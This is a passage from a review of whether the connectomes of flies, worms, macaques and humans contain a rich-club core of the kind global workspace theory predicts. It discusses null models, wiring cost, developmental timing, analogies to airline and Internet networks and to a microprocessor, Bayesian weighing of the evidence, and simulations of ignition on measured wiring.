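As in the macaque, a core with a mundane explanation could still pass on signals. But the table shows that the fly's wiring departs most from chance in its local loops. Roughly three in five neurons have at least one partner that connects back to them. In the most common kind of pair, one neuron excites its partner and the partner inhibits it. Pairs in which both neurons excite each other are rarer than expected. Mutual excitation would be the simplest way to sustain ignition, so the fly's local loops look more suited to limiting activity, though longer excitatory loops could still sustain ignition.

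Lin and colleagues treat all connections of five or more synapses as equal, although the strongest has 2,358, so they could have missed a core of unusually strong connections. They checked that connectedness, sparsity, reciprocity and clustering do not depend on the five-synapse threshold, but they do not list the rich club among these properties. Their map also lacks gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between neurons, and signalling by neuropeptides.

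### The largest hubs are inhibitory

Lin and colleagues discuss why the neurons with the highest degrees are not densely connected to one another. Part of the reason may be that most of them release GABA, which inhibits other neurons in the fly, and large GABA-releasing neurons connect to each other less often than chance predicts. The highest-degree neurons do not form separate groups in different parts of the brain, because they remain in one connected network even when all other neurons are removed.

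Many of these large neurons have reciprocal connections with more than half of their partners, so they inhibit the same cells that drive them. One known example is the APL neuron, which provides feedback inhibition throughout the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning and memory. It restrains activity within the mushroom body and does not carry signals from there to the rest of the brain.

Some of these neurons also don't act as single units. Experiments have shown that activity can stay within one part of such a cell, so its branches may carry out separate computations. A neuron with thousands of partners may therefore never send them all the same signal. This is a problem for any measure based on degree, because such measures assume that any input to a node can reach everything the node connects to.

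The known inhibitory hubs could suppress contents competing for a workspace, but each works inside one region. Inhibition would have to reach across regions to select between contents from different senses.

### What happens when the hubs are gone

Lin and colleagues also tested how much the brain depends on its hubs. They started with the largest strongly connected component, the largest set of neurons in which every member can reach every other along a directed path. In the intact brain it contains 93.3 per cent of all neurons. The shortest path between two members averages 4.42 steps and is never longer than 13. The researchers then removed neurons in batches of 2,500, starting with those of the highest degree, and checked whether the component stayed in one piece.

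When the researchers removed neurons in order of degree, starting with the highest, the component stayed whole until they reached neurons with a degree of about 50. The average degree is 41, so they had by then removed every neuron with a degree well above average. The component then split into two parts of roughly equal size, the left and right halves of the brain. When they started with the lowest degrees instead, the component shrank but never split. They conclude that the brain's connectedness does not depend on a small population of neurons.

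In the fly, a signal that can get from one region to another through the hubs can almost always get there without them. This is the study's clearest evidence against the kind of bottleneck that Shanahan's account of competition requires.

The test is lenient, however, because it counts any remaining path regardless of length, and a broadcast that lasts a fraction of a second could not use very long ones. The way the network finally breaks up also suggests that high-degree neurons help join the two sides of the brain. About 11 per cent of the brain's own neurons have outputs in both hemispheres, compared with 17 per cent of those in the rich club. Damage to the rich club might therefore leave every region reachable but make communication across the midline slow or weak.

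### Broadcasters and integrators

In the fly study, Lin and colleagues define "broadcasters" as rich-club neurons with at least five times as many outputs as inputs, and "integrators" as those with at least five times as many inputs as outputs. They call the fivefold threshold arbitrary. The name "broadcaster" may suggest a workspace neuron, but the label is based only on these connection counts. The researchers included only neurons that lie entirely within the brain, because the map doesn't show all the partners of neurons that extend outside it. They found 676 broadcasters and 638 integrators, and classed the remaining 37,093 neurons as balanced.

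A workspace has to collect from many processes and distribute to many, and the ratio of outputs to inputs does not measure this. By this definition, a neuron that receives from 10 cells and sends to 50 is a broadcaster, but one that receives from 200 and sends to 900 is not, because its ratio is only 4.5. The definition favours neurons that relay signals from a few sources, and it classes the cells most like a workspace hub as balanced.

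The identity of the broadcasters confirms this. Many are intrinsic to the optic lobes or carry signals from the central brain back to them, and few are intrinsic to the central brain. They include many Mi1 and Tm3 cells, which help detect motion. These cell types repeat across the visual field, and each cell sends information about one small patch of the scene to many other neurons within the visual system.

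Some of these cells may also have been labeled broadcasters because of missing data. Lin and colleagues did their analysis before the photoreceptors were fully traced, and many broadcasters in the optic lobe connect with photoreceptors. If the map is missing a cell's inputs from the eye, it overstates how much the cell's outputs outnumber its inputs.

A core could instead have integrators that gather signals and separate broadcasters that send them out. That would require strong routes from the first group to the second, the kind of internal route that Kanai's measures test for. The integrators are at least better placed than the broadcasters, since many lie in the central brain or bring visual signals to it. A large fraction of the integrators release dopamine, and Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be active in learning. The lists of both groups are public, so anyone could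 count the paths between them.

Another analysis in the study also suggests that convergence and divergence happen in different places. Lin and colleagues calculated where a signal would end up if it moved from neuron to neuron at random along the connections. It would spend 61.2 per cent of its time in 3 per cent of the neurons. Many of these make connections in the gnathal ganglia, a region near the midline with many links to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. When the researchers traced the signal backwards, it concentrated in a set of neurons, many of them near the eyes and antennae. Signals therefore tend to fan out near the senses and converge near the routes to the body, whereas in a workspace they would converge first and then fan out.

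### Eleven neurons in the worm

The worm comes much closer to having a bottleneck. Kim and Min describe a 2013 study in which Towlson and colleagues analysed 279 of its neurons and found a rich club of 11. Ten of these are command interneurons, which control forward and backward crawling, and they form five left-right pairs (AVA, AVB, AVD, AVE and PVC). The eleventh, DVA, senses when the body stretches and adjusts the same circuits.

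These 11 neurons are about 4 per cent of the total, but they take part in 52 per cent of the connections between modules. They are also tightly linked to each other. The efficiency of a network is the average of 1 divided by the path length over all pairs of nodes, so it equals 1 if every pair has a direct connection. Among the 11 neurons it is 0.92, which means that at least 84 per cent of the pairs connect directly. Among the other 268 neurons it is 0.38.

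Towlson and colleagues ignored the direction of the connections. *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* took the direction of the chemical synapses into account and again found that the hubs were mostly command interneurons.

A third method identifies almost the same neurons. *The hourglass organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* starts from paths that run forward from sensory to motor neurons and looks for a small set of neurons that covers 90 per cent of them. The resulting ten neurons all belong to the rich club. The only club member missing is the left AVD neuron, which is added along with three others when the target rises to 95 per cent. This overlap is informative because the rich-club test ignores which neurons are inputs or outputs. The overlap shows that the worm's well-connected hubs also lie between sensing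 and acting.

The worm's core is therefore small and carries most of the traffic, two properties of a workspace that are doubtful in the fly. Signals in the core would also have to compete, because a worm can't crawl forwards and backwards at once. But the forward paths can't establish that the core broadcasts, because they end at motor neurons, whereas a workspace would also return its content to the processes for perception, memory and evaluation. A circuit that only used sensory input to choose between two movements would have the same forward paths. Recordings of activity are needed to tell whether the command neurons also affect the rest of the nervous system.

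The worm's core is also small partly because its nervous system is small. The fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons, but its average neuron has only about twice as many partners. For 11 neurons to contact all the others directly, each would need about 24 outputs in the worm and more than 11,000 in the fly. A core in a brain of the fly's size would need many more members, or several steps to reach the other neurons. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing networks of such different sizes, and they also used a different criterion for core membership. The figures of 4 and 31 per cent therefore do not show that the worm is more centralised in the way workspace theory requires.

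### Other connections, other clubs

Even in the worm, membership of the core depends on which signals count as connections. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small proteins that can travel some distance to any cell with the right receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* reports a rich club of 156 neurons in this network, more than half the nervous system. Its connection density is 0.68, about twice that of the whole network. Restricting the map to the more sensitive receptors gave a club of similar size.

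The network of signaling by monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, has its own rich club. According to *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, this club consists of sensory and motor neurons, whereas the rich club of the wired network consists entirely of interneurons. Monoamines reach many cells at once, which makes them a more literal form of broadcast than any synapse. But they usually act over seconds or longer by changing how readily cells respond, and a workspace would have to pass on specific content much faster.

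The result can also depend on how connections are represented, even when the data are the same. In an ordinary network an edge joins two neurons, but in a hypergraph it can join several. *Higher-order rich clubs and configuration models on general directed hypergraphs* (2026) extends the rich-club test to such groups and applies it to the worm and the larval fly. In the larva, one of the resulting clubs consists of seven neurons, none of which belongs to the ordinary rich club. Workspace theory describes what a core does, which could depend on groups of cells as easily as on pairs, so it gives anatomists no reason to prefer one of these clubs to the other.

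### Hub regions and hub neurons

An earlier map of the fly brain, with regions as nodes, seemed to show a compact core. Shih, Sporns and colleagues (2015) built it for *Connectomics-Based Analysis of Information Flow in the Drosophila Brain*, using light-microscope images of 12,995 neurons, about a tenth of those in the brain. They could not see synapses at this resolution, so they predicted from each neuron's shape which end receives signals and which sends them. They then counted how many of each neuron's branches end in each of 49 regions.

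The map has five modules: one for smell, one for hearing and touch, one for vision on each side, and one labelled pre-motor. The innermost parts of the rich club contain nine of the 49 regions. Eight of them form four left-right pairs, and the ninth is the fan-shaped body, a structure in the middle of the brain. Every module has at least one member in the club. Most of the paired regions send about as much as they receive. This set resembles a workspace much more than the 40,000 neurons do, because it has inputs from several senses, balanced input and output, and links between modules.

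Shih and colleagues interpreted the club as a motor centre that would receive signals from the senses and send commands to the body. The giant fibre neurons, which trigger the fly's escape, have many of their receiving branches in two of the club's paired regions. The researchers also noted that their measures did not pick out the mushroom body, despite its known importance, and concluded that connection strength may not be enough to identify the important regions. When they separated excitatory from inhibitory neurons, they found that the fan-shaped body mainly inhibits one of the paired club regions, so a dense connection between two hubs can serve to suppress activity.

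The club of nine regions and the club of 40,000 neurons reflect different properties of the brain's wiring. If a region contains 1,000 neurons that each link one other region to another, it may be the brain's biggest hub on a map of regions. Yet it contains no hubs on a map of neurons, and a signal arriving from one region can leave only through the few cells it reaches. Conversely, the APL neuron has a very large number of partners, but nearly all of them are in the mushroom body, so it adds almost nothing to that region's links with others.

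Density changes with the choice of node too. In the map by Shih and colleagues, 80 per cent of all possible pathways between regions contain at least one fibre, whereas fewer than 0.02 per cent of the possible connections between neurons exist. Most pairs of regions are therefore directly connected, so the region-level club depends on differences in connection strength, while the neuron-level club depends on the number of partners alone. The number of region-level clubs is also open to dispute. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* (Rubinov, 2016) used data from the same image collection and reported two clubs.

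The region-level and neuron-level maps can differ sharply, as they do for the fan-shaped body. It belongs to the region-level core, yet Lin and colleagues found that it has one of the highest proportions of internal connections of any region. These findings are compatible, because a region can have strong links with the rest of the brain and still do most of its work internally. But a workspace theorist who looked only at the region-level map would conclude that other regions exchange information through the fan-shaped body, while the neuron-level map might suggest that it is a specialised processor.

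Shanahan's theory concerns processes, which lie between these levels. One way to get closer to them is the classification in Mehta, Goldin and Ascoli's *Circuit analysis of the Drosophila brain using connectivity-based neuronal classification* (2023), which puts neurons in the same class if they have the same probabilities of connecting to each of the other classes, whichever region they lie in. A core made of such classes would be easier to relate to the theory, although cells with similar connections don't necessarily carry out a process together.

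### The larva and its learning centre

In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding and colleagues (2023) mapped the whole brain of a fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses. They found that signals from different senses and from the two hemispheres come together throughout the brain. The most recurrent circuits, those with the most feedback loops, involve the input and output neurons of the learning centre. Neurons that send commands to the nerve cord also send abundant feedback to the brain.

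This feedback around a learning centre is evidence for theories that tie the workspace to learning and memory, as Zacks and Jablonka's does for basal vertebrates. A structure that receives processed signals, evaluates them and feeds the result back would carry out part of the workspace cycle. But any theory of learning would also predict such feedback, since the animal has to compare what it expected with what happened.

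The mushroom body is less central in the adult maps. It is not in the region-level core, and Lin and colleagues found that patterns of three neurons occur there about as often as in random networks. The larva and adult may differ, but researchers have also tested them differently. *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila* points out that researchers have studied some features only in the larva and others only in the adult. An apparent change during development may therefore only reflect what they chose to measure.

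### Brain and nerve cord together

The brain maps cut off the neurons that extend from the brain to the body. Lin and colleagues predicted that the neurons running between the brain and the nerve cord belong to a rich club of the whole nervous system. Two newer maps can be used to test this. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) mapped the central nervous system of a male fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a female together, with about 160,000 neurons.

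In the female, 1,316 descending neurons run from the brain to the cord and 1,849 ascending neurons run the other way. Bates and colleagues found that both groups lie on many of the shortest paths from sensory neurons to effectors, the neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs. This agrees with the prediction but does not test it, because they measured the neurons' positions on paths, not whether these neurons preferentially connect to each other. Some of the result is unavoidable, since any path between the brain and the cord has to pass through the neck.

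To estimate how strongly one neuron can affect another, the researchers calculated how a constant signal entering the first would spread through the network. They weighted each connection by its share of the receiving cell's synapses. By this measure, effectors are most strongly influenced by sensors in the same part of the body. Throat muscles, for example, respond mostly to throat sensors. Ascending and descending neurons link these local loops into groups for behaviours such as walking, feeding and escape.

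Bates and colleagues see this as evidence against a central executive that chooses every action. They compare the fly to robots in which each behaviour has its own controller and some controllers can override others. This design can resolve conflicts between behaviours without passing signals through a shared hub. The fly's head-orienting and flight-steering circuits influence each other directly, so neither needs access to a workspace to affect the other.

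The study also divides the nervous system into 13 large networks, two of which are the obvious candidates for a more central role. One corresponds to the central complex, which includes the fan-shaped body and handles navigation. The other contains the olfactory system and most of the mushroom body. Both receive only weak input from the other networks and have little influence on effectors. Their output neurons strongly affect only a few ascending and descending neurons. Bates and colleagues describe the two structures as supervisors of particular actions, mainly moving and steering.

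Weak connections on both sides are evidence against placing a workspace in either structure. They also fit poorly with the map by Shih and colleagues, in which the fan-shaped body is one of the hubs. The way Bates and colleagues defined the networks may explain part of the difference. Their algorithm groups strongly connected neurons into the same network, so it may count cells that bring signals to the central complex as part of the complex itself.

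Their evidence against a common exchange is weaker than their evidence for local control. They began with the sensors and effectors, which makes short loops through the body easier to find. A process that changes what the fly remembers or expects may matter a great deal but have little immediate effect on any muscle. The influence measure also ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits, and it assumes that responses grow in proportion to their inputs. Ignition involves a threshold, so this measure could not detect it even if it occurred. Only 18 per cent of the synapses the software detected have an identified cell on both sides, so many weaker routes may be missing.

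Bates and colleagues do not report a rich-club test in their main text. Running one on both new maps, with the links between regions held fixed, would show whether including the nerve cord produces a core that the brain map lacked. With maps from several flies, researchers could also check whether the same cells are hubs in each. Lin and colleagues had only one animal, so they could not tell which features of its brain were typical of flies.

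## Other reasons a network may have a core

A core is evidence for a workspace only if brains without a workspace are less likely to have a core. Kaiser reviewed connectomes from ten species, including the roundworm, the fruit fly, the pigeon and humans, and reports that all of them have modules and hubs. Either all these species have something like a workspace, or hubs have other causes. Two likely causes are the resources that long connections require and the order in which neurons form. Rich clubs also occur in networks that are not workspaces, such as the world's airline routes.

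### Distance and wiring cost

Brain regions connect mostly to their neighbours, because long fibres take up space and use energy. The random networks that most rich-club studies use for comparison don't preserve this pattern, because they are made by swapping the ends of randomly chosen connections, which usually turns short connections into long ones. A feature of the real brain may therefore look special when any network with mostly short connections would have it.

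Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014) made a fairer comparison in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*. They used Hagmann's map of the human cortex, with 998 regions and 17,865 connections, and generated 20 networks of each of three kinds. All three kinds preserve each region's number of connections, and the ordinary random networks have no other restriction. For the length-preserving networks, they rejected any swap of connections that gave a region more total wiring than it has in the real cortex. For the shortened networks, they accepted only swaps that reduced the wiring.

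| | Real cortex | Random | Length-preserving | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean connection length | 27.6 mm | 76.0 mm | 27.5 mm | 19.4 mm |
| Weighted density among the 100 best-connected regions | 0.164 | 0.106 | 0.163 | 0.164 |
| Modularity | 0.558 | 0.087 | 0.477 | 0.567 |
| Efficiency | 0.174 | 0.260 | 0.214 | 0.162 |

The weighted density is 1 when the network's strongest connections link every pair of hubs. By this measure, the cortex has a clear rich club compared with ordinary random networks, but not compared with networks whose wiring is equally long or shorter. Samu and colleagues explain that the cortex's hubs lie close together, so a network of mostly short connections will link many of them anyway.

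The cortex is also less efficient than the length-preserving networks, so the same amount of wire could have linked its regions by shorter paths. *Resolving inter-regional communication capacity in the human connectome* similarly reports that 86 per cent of the shortest paths are shorter in random networks that roughly preserve connection lengths than in the real brain. These results count against the idea that evolution arranged the long connections mainly to shorten paths across the brain.

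Samu and colleagues also found another kind of core by repeatedly removing weakly connected regions, as in k-core decomposition, but adding up the strengths of the connections instead of counting them. The 100 regions that remained were more strongly connected to each other than the equivalent core in the random or length-preserving networks, though not the shortened ones. Wiring length therefore explains this core less well than it explains the rich club. But this core is also less suited to broadcasting, because it has direct connections to only 33 per cent of the other regions, compared with 89 per cent for the 100 regions of the rich club.

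Roberts, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of geometry to the human connectome*, concluded that geometry makes a "major, but not definitive, contribution" to the network's shape. Trinkle, Foxley and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to mice in *The role of spatial embedding in mouse brain networks*. As they describe it, researchers fit a curve for the typical strength of a connection at each distance and subtract it from the actual strengths, on a logarithmic scale. They also correct for how the spread around the curve changes with distance. They then shuffle the remaining differences among all pairs of regions, add the effect of distance back in, and adjust the strengths until the network has its original mix of strongly and weakly connected regions.

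In the resulting networks, distance alone determines where the hubs are. Roberts and colleagues found that real human hubs lie further from the centre of the brain than the hubs in these networks, and that rich-club connections are longer than geometry predicts.

The two human studies are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Samu and colleagues kept each hub's location and total wiring length fixed, while Roberts and colleagues let the hubs move. Together, the results suggest that the density of the rich club largely follows from where the hubs are and how much wiring they have, but that distance alone does not explain why the hubs are there.

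Models that build a network from scratch also show the limits of distance as an explanation. *Generative models of the human connectome* (2015) describes a model of 40 adults' brain networks whose only rule was to make long connections less likely. When the penalty on length was strong enough to produce realistic clustering, the model made too few long connections. Weakening the penalty produced enough of them but far too little clustering. According to *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, networks that balance short wiring against short paths develop both modules and hubs, though this balance doesn't fully explain the networks of the macaque cortex or the worm. Short paths are useful in any network that carries signals, whether or not it broadcasts them.

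Modules can have a similar effect to distance. In *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, Rubinov generated random networks that preserve the total connection strength within each module and the strength of each region. These networks reproduced four rich clubs, two in the mouse and two in the fly, with 95 to 104 per cent of their real density. A hub has more connection strength than its own module can take up, and much of the excess has to go to other hubs. Rubinov calls the clubs spandrels, after the triangular spaces left between an arch and the rectangular frame around it. The fly's neuron-level club, which disappears when the links between brain regions are held fixed, may have a similar explanation.

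Some of the apparent influence of distance comes from the imaging method. Trinkle and colleagues compared diffusion scans of five mouse brains with a map based on tracers. The scans underestimated the relative strength of long connections by up to a factor of 100 and placed the hubs near the centre of the brain. In the tracer map, 17 per cent of the hubs' total strength was in the isocortex, the main part of the cortex. The diffusion maps had no hubs there and exaggerated those in the thalamus and midbrain.

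If human scans have the same bias, Samu and colleagues overestimated how much of the rich club can be explained by distance. The subcortical hubs that Schulte and colleagues found would also be less certain, although the team took steps to protect long connections. The bias can't be overwhelming in humans, since Roberts and colleagues also used diffusion data and still found hubs away from the centre.

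### Older neurons and early connections

A growing network can acquire hubs simply because some nodes are older. In the Barabási–Albert model, proposed in 1999, nodes join one at a time and are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. If each new node makes m links, the ith node to join has about m√(N/i) links once the network has N nodes. With three links per new node and 100,000 nodes, the 100th node has about 95 links and the 50,000th has about four.

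Colizza, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested networks of this kind in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks* and found that the nodes with the very highest degrees had more connections to each other than in random networks with the same degrees. These networks contain a rich club by the common criterion, even though they perform no function.

In the worm, researchers can compare this idea with the birth times of real neurons. Comparable data do not exist for more complex animals, according to *Developmental time windows for axon growth influence neuronal network topology*. The worm's neurons form in two bursts, one before hatching and one after. *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* counts 16 hubs, all among the 201 neurons that form before hatching. Kim and Min report that the 11 neurons of the rich club appear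 before the body's main period of elongation.

Early birth may also explain some of the long connections. Varier and Kaiser (2011), in *Neural Development Features*, compared the worm with networks that grow at random in space and found that most neurons with long-distance links between them form early and at about the same time. They suggest that these neurons may have made contact early. If the neurons connected while the embryo was still short, the connection could have stretched as the body grew. This weakens the argument that long connections between hubs must be useful because they require a lot of resources. The worm still has to maintain them, but they may have required few resources to make.

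Early birth alone doesn't make a neuron a hub, since 185 of the 201 early neurons did not become one. *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization* also describes "satellite connectors", neurons with relatively few connections spread over several modules. About 90 per cent of these form before hatching, much like the hubs. A model in which older neurons simply collect more connections doesn't predict this. Early neurons may instead be better able to reach several parts of the nervous system, or the worm may need the links between modules first.

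### Airports, physicists and the Internet

Colizza and colleagues also looked for rich clubs in four real networks, only one of them biological.

| Nodes | Connections | Number of nodes | Number of connections | Rich club compared with random networks of the same degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | joint papers | 15,179 | 43,011 | strong |
| Airports | direct flights | 3,880 | 18,810 | mild |
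| Yeast proteins | interactions | 4,713 | 14,846 | none |
| Networks of Internet providers | links between them | 11,174 | 23,409 | none |

A rich club may have little to do with passing on signals. In the physicists' coauthorship network, for example, everyone who wrote a paper together is linked, so a few papers with many authors can create a dense group among the most prolific physicists.

The airline network is a closer comparison, because it uses hubs to connect distant places. *Prefrontal connectomics* says this network resembles the brain partly because both exist in physical space, where long connections require more resources. But a hub airport sends each passenger to one destination, whereas a workspace sends the same content to many processes. A map of nodes and edges can look the same in both cases.

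Researchers have disagreed about whether the Internet has a rich club. Shi Zhou and Raúl Mondragón introduced the rich-club coefficient in *The Rich-Club Phenomenon In The Internet Topology* (2004). They found that the providers with the most links are densely connected to each other, and that this density rises with the number of links. Colizza and colleagues replied that it also rises in random networks. In their Internet map, the rule of thumb used for the pigeon gives a probability of about 1 that two providers with 216 links each are connected, and the largest provider has 2,389 links. Chance alone would therefore connect nearly all of the largest providers to each other. Colizza and colleagues compared the map with random networks of the same degrees and found no rich club. They suggest that the Internet's backbone consists of the links that carry the most traffic, which can't be identified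 by counting links.

*Why the Internet is so 'small'?* (2010) nevertheless describes a rich club among the 20 best-connected providers, because it uses the original definition, which measures how densely the hubs connect. Both descriptions are accurate, since the other is about whether the hubs' degrees explain that density. The dispute over the macaque cortex is similar.

### Origin and function

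A workspace theorist can reply that explaining how a core arises doesn't show what it does. Its links can carry signals whatever their origin, and features that began as by-products often acquire uses as animals evolve. A brain that already had a core might come to depend on it to exchange signals.

The null models may also control for too much. The length-preserving networks of Samu and colleagues share 49 per cent of their connections with the real cortex, and each hub keeps the same amount of wiring. If evolution gave the hubs that wiring, or placed them near each other, so that they could exchange signals, the null model already includes the effect of the selection it is meant to test for. A match with the real brain would then not be evidence against a function for the core.

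The core's high wiring cost in macaques and humans suggested that it is useful there, and data from rats give this reply some support too. *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome* reports that connections within the rich club are on average 1.25 times as long as those between regions outside it, and have 1.65 times the wiring cost, measured as length multiplied by strength.

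The reply is sound, but it leaves the theorist with less evidence. The argument from wiring was persuasive partly because a core seemed unlikely to exist without a purpose. If ordinary geometry or growth can produce a core, finding one shows only that a broadcast would have routes to use.

### A complete map of a microprocessor

We can check interpretations of a computer chip's wiring against a full account of how the chip works, which we don't yet have for a brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of all 3,510 of its switching transistors. Their map was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

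Jonas and Kording used an algorithm that sorts transistors into types by their connections and positions. They applied it to a part of the chip with three registers, small stores for single numbers. The algorithm found sensible groups. One contained transistors that hold a value from one clock tick to the next, and another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and the data bus, a set of shared wires. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, so the groups reflect differences in the surrounding circuits, not in the transistors themselves.

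The analysis also didn't reveal how the processor works. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. Jonas and Kording could describe this cycle because engineers had designed it, but they could not have derived it from the groups. The wiring doesn't determine which game the chip plays either, since the same transistors run all three games and the instructions come from memory.

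The data bus in a typical computer has some of the features of a workspace, because one component at a time puts a value on the bus and any of the others can read it. An anatomist who found these shared wires would still have to work out that the components take turns and what the values mean.

Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases exactly one game failed. Of these 186 transistors, the ones needed only for Donkey Kong carry out simple operations that happen to matter for starting that game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specialised for it. Damaging a hub can therefore show that it is necessary for a behaviour without showing what it contributes.

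Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison with brains has limits. A small team designed the chip, and neurons have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel on a much larger scale. The wiring analysis used one algorithm on one part of the chip, so a better method might recover more. Jonas and Kording think better theories would help, because someone who knew that processors contain circuits for addition could have searched for them. Workspace theorists have such a theory, so they are in a better position than someone who looks for patterns without a hypothesis. They could test their measures of a core on the chip before relying on them in a brain.

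### How much should a core change our minds?

An example with invented numbers shows how these findings affect the evidence. Suppose that 95 per cent of brains with a workspace have a core, and so do 80 per cent of brains without one. Suppose also that before looking at an animal's connectome we think it equally likely to have a workspace or not. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(core | workspace) / P(core | no workspace)

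If the connectome has a core, the odds become 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19 to 1, and the probability of a workspace rises from 50 to 54 per cent. If a reliable map shows no core, the odds become 0.05/0.20, or 1 to 4, and the probability falls to 20 per cent. The absence of a core is much stronger evidence than its presence, because cores are common in brains with and without a workspace, while brains with a workspace rarely lack a core.

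A more selective finding would be stronger evidence. Suppose that 60 per cent of brains with a workspace, but only 10 per cent of the others, had a core denser than the cores of networks with the same wiring lengths and modules. Finding such a core would raise the probability of a workspace from 50 to 86 per cent. This is the practical reason to use stricter null models, even though a brain with a workspace could fail to pass them.

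To replace the invented numbers, researchers would have to identify brains with and without a workspace by some means other than their wiring, map both groups with the same method, and apply a definition of a core fixed beforehand. Brains without a workspace are harder to identify, because theorists don't agree on any nervous system that lacks one. Chips and airline networks show that a core can exist without a workspace, but not how often this happens in brains. Related species may also have inherited the same core, so ten mammals would not count as ten independent cases. The starting probability matters too, since someone who gave the fly a 10 per cent chance of having a workspace would raise it only to about 12 per cent after finding a core.

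Failing to find a core is strong evidence against a workspace only if the map is reliable. An incomplete map might, for example, miss 30 per cent of real cores, whether or not the brain has a workspace.

| Result | Brains with a workspace | Brains without one | Probability of a workspace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete map, core found | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Complete map, no core found | 5% | 20% | 20% |
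| Incomplete map, core found | 66.5% | 56% | 54% |
| Incomplete map, no core found | 33.5% | 44% | 43% |

Failing to find a core now lowers the probability only to 43 per cent, because most brains with a workspace and no visible core have a core that the map missed. A map can easily miss a core if the connections it lacks are the ones between hubs. *Towards Modelling The Internet Topology* reports that most of the links missing from early Internet maps joined well-connected providers, and that the density among those providers was much higher in fuller maps. In brains, tracer studies have tended to miss weak pathways between distant areas. Before treating the absence of a core as evidence, researchers could delete such pathways from a well-mapped brain that has a core and see how often the core disappears.

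## Simulated activity on measured wiring

In a simulation, researchers can keep the wiring fixed and vary how strong the connections are, which of them excite and which inhibit, and how each region or cell responds to its inputs. They can then see which kinds of activity the wiring allows.

Suppose a hub is connected in both directions to four regions that are not connected to each other, and every connection has weight w. A pulse of size 1 at the hub produces activity of size w in each region one step later. Each region then sends back w², so the hub receives 4w² after two steps. If w is 0.4, the pulse returns at size 0.64 and fades. If w is 0.6, it returns at size 1.44 and grows with each round. The threshold between fading and growing is w = 0.5. For a hub with 100 such partners, the threshold is 0.1, so better-connected hubs can sustain activity through weaker connections.

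If the hub's outputs are inhibitory, the hub in the same diagram suppresses every region it reaches. If those regions are already silent, a pulse at the hub has no visible effect. A map that records only which connections exist would look the same in all of these cases.

The example lacks the threshold that ignition requires, because whether a pulse fades or grows depends only on w, not on the pulse's size. To reproduce a threshold, modellers have to add cells that respond disproportionately to strong input and have a maximum firing rate.

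### Workspaces built to order

The first workspace simulations used wiring that the modellers designed themselves. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) stimulated a chain of four model areas. Every stimulus caused a brief pulse of activity in the two areas nearest the input. The activity spread to the two higher areas, where feedback sustained it, only if the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold. As the theory requires, the ignited neurons all coded for one object and inhibited those that coded for others.

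Shanahan had a similar aim in a 2006 model, in which groups of artificial neurons competed over which pattern a shared workspace would settle into. The winning pattern went back to all the groups and started the next round. A simulated robot used these rounds to rehearse the consequences of its actions, and it reproduced a 1949 experiment in which rats seemed able to look ahead. Shanahan later built a version of the broadcast with more realistic spiking neurons. In *Modeling the Neural Basis of Cognitive Integration and Consciousness*, he and Dustin Connor present several such models and argue that a workspace is likely to emerge in small-world brain networks.

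These models show that a core can support broadcast and competition, two of the three roles Shanahan gives it, but they can't show that a brain works this way, because the modellers built the workspace in. Shanahan acknowledges that more than one mechanism can usually produce the same behaviour. He also points out that his workspace models did not cover how new coalitions form, and that the model where coalitions did form had no core.

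### Cascades and rhythms

The simplest simulations on measured wiring treat each region as active or inactive. *Optimized connectome architecture for sensory-motor integration* describes one of these, the linear threshold model, in which a region becomes active only when a certain proportion of its neighbours are active.

In the seven-region network from the start, where H joins the modules A-B-C and D-E-F, the spread of activity depends heavily on that proportion. If it is 30 per cent, activity that starts at C spreads to A and B, then to H, then to D and E, then to F. Activity that starts at H reaches every region in only two steps. If the proportion is 50 per cent, activity that starts at H does not spread, because each of H's neighbours has three neighbours and only one of them is active.

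In 2015 Bratislav Mišić, Olaf Sporns and colleagues applied a model of this kind, previously used to study social networks, to a diffusion map of the human brain. They wanted to know how the brain's connections constrain the spread of a local disturbance, according to *On the cover of Neuron*, a note from CNetS, a research group at Indiana University. They found that hubs and a backbone of pathways helped cascades spread early on. Cascades that started in different places could speed each other up, or compete and eventually become integrated.

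This supports the idea that hubs help signals travel widely. But the threshold rule has no inhibition, and the diffusion map doesn't show which direction connections run, so the model lets every connection spread activity both ways. The model also integrates competing cascades, which differs from the winner-takes-all competition in a workspace.

Gollo, Zalesky and colleagues (2015), in *Dwelling Quietly in the Rich Club*, asked whether hubs behave differently from other regions just because of their position. They used the macaque matrix of 242 regions in which Harriger and colleagues had found a rich club, and gave every region the same internal dynamics. Each region had one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, and its activity was chaotic without input from other regions. Signals took 15 milliseconds to travel between regions.

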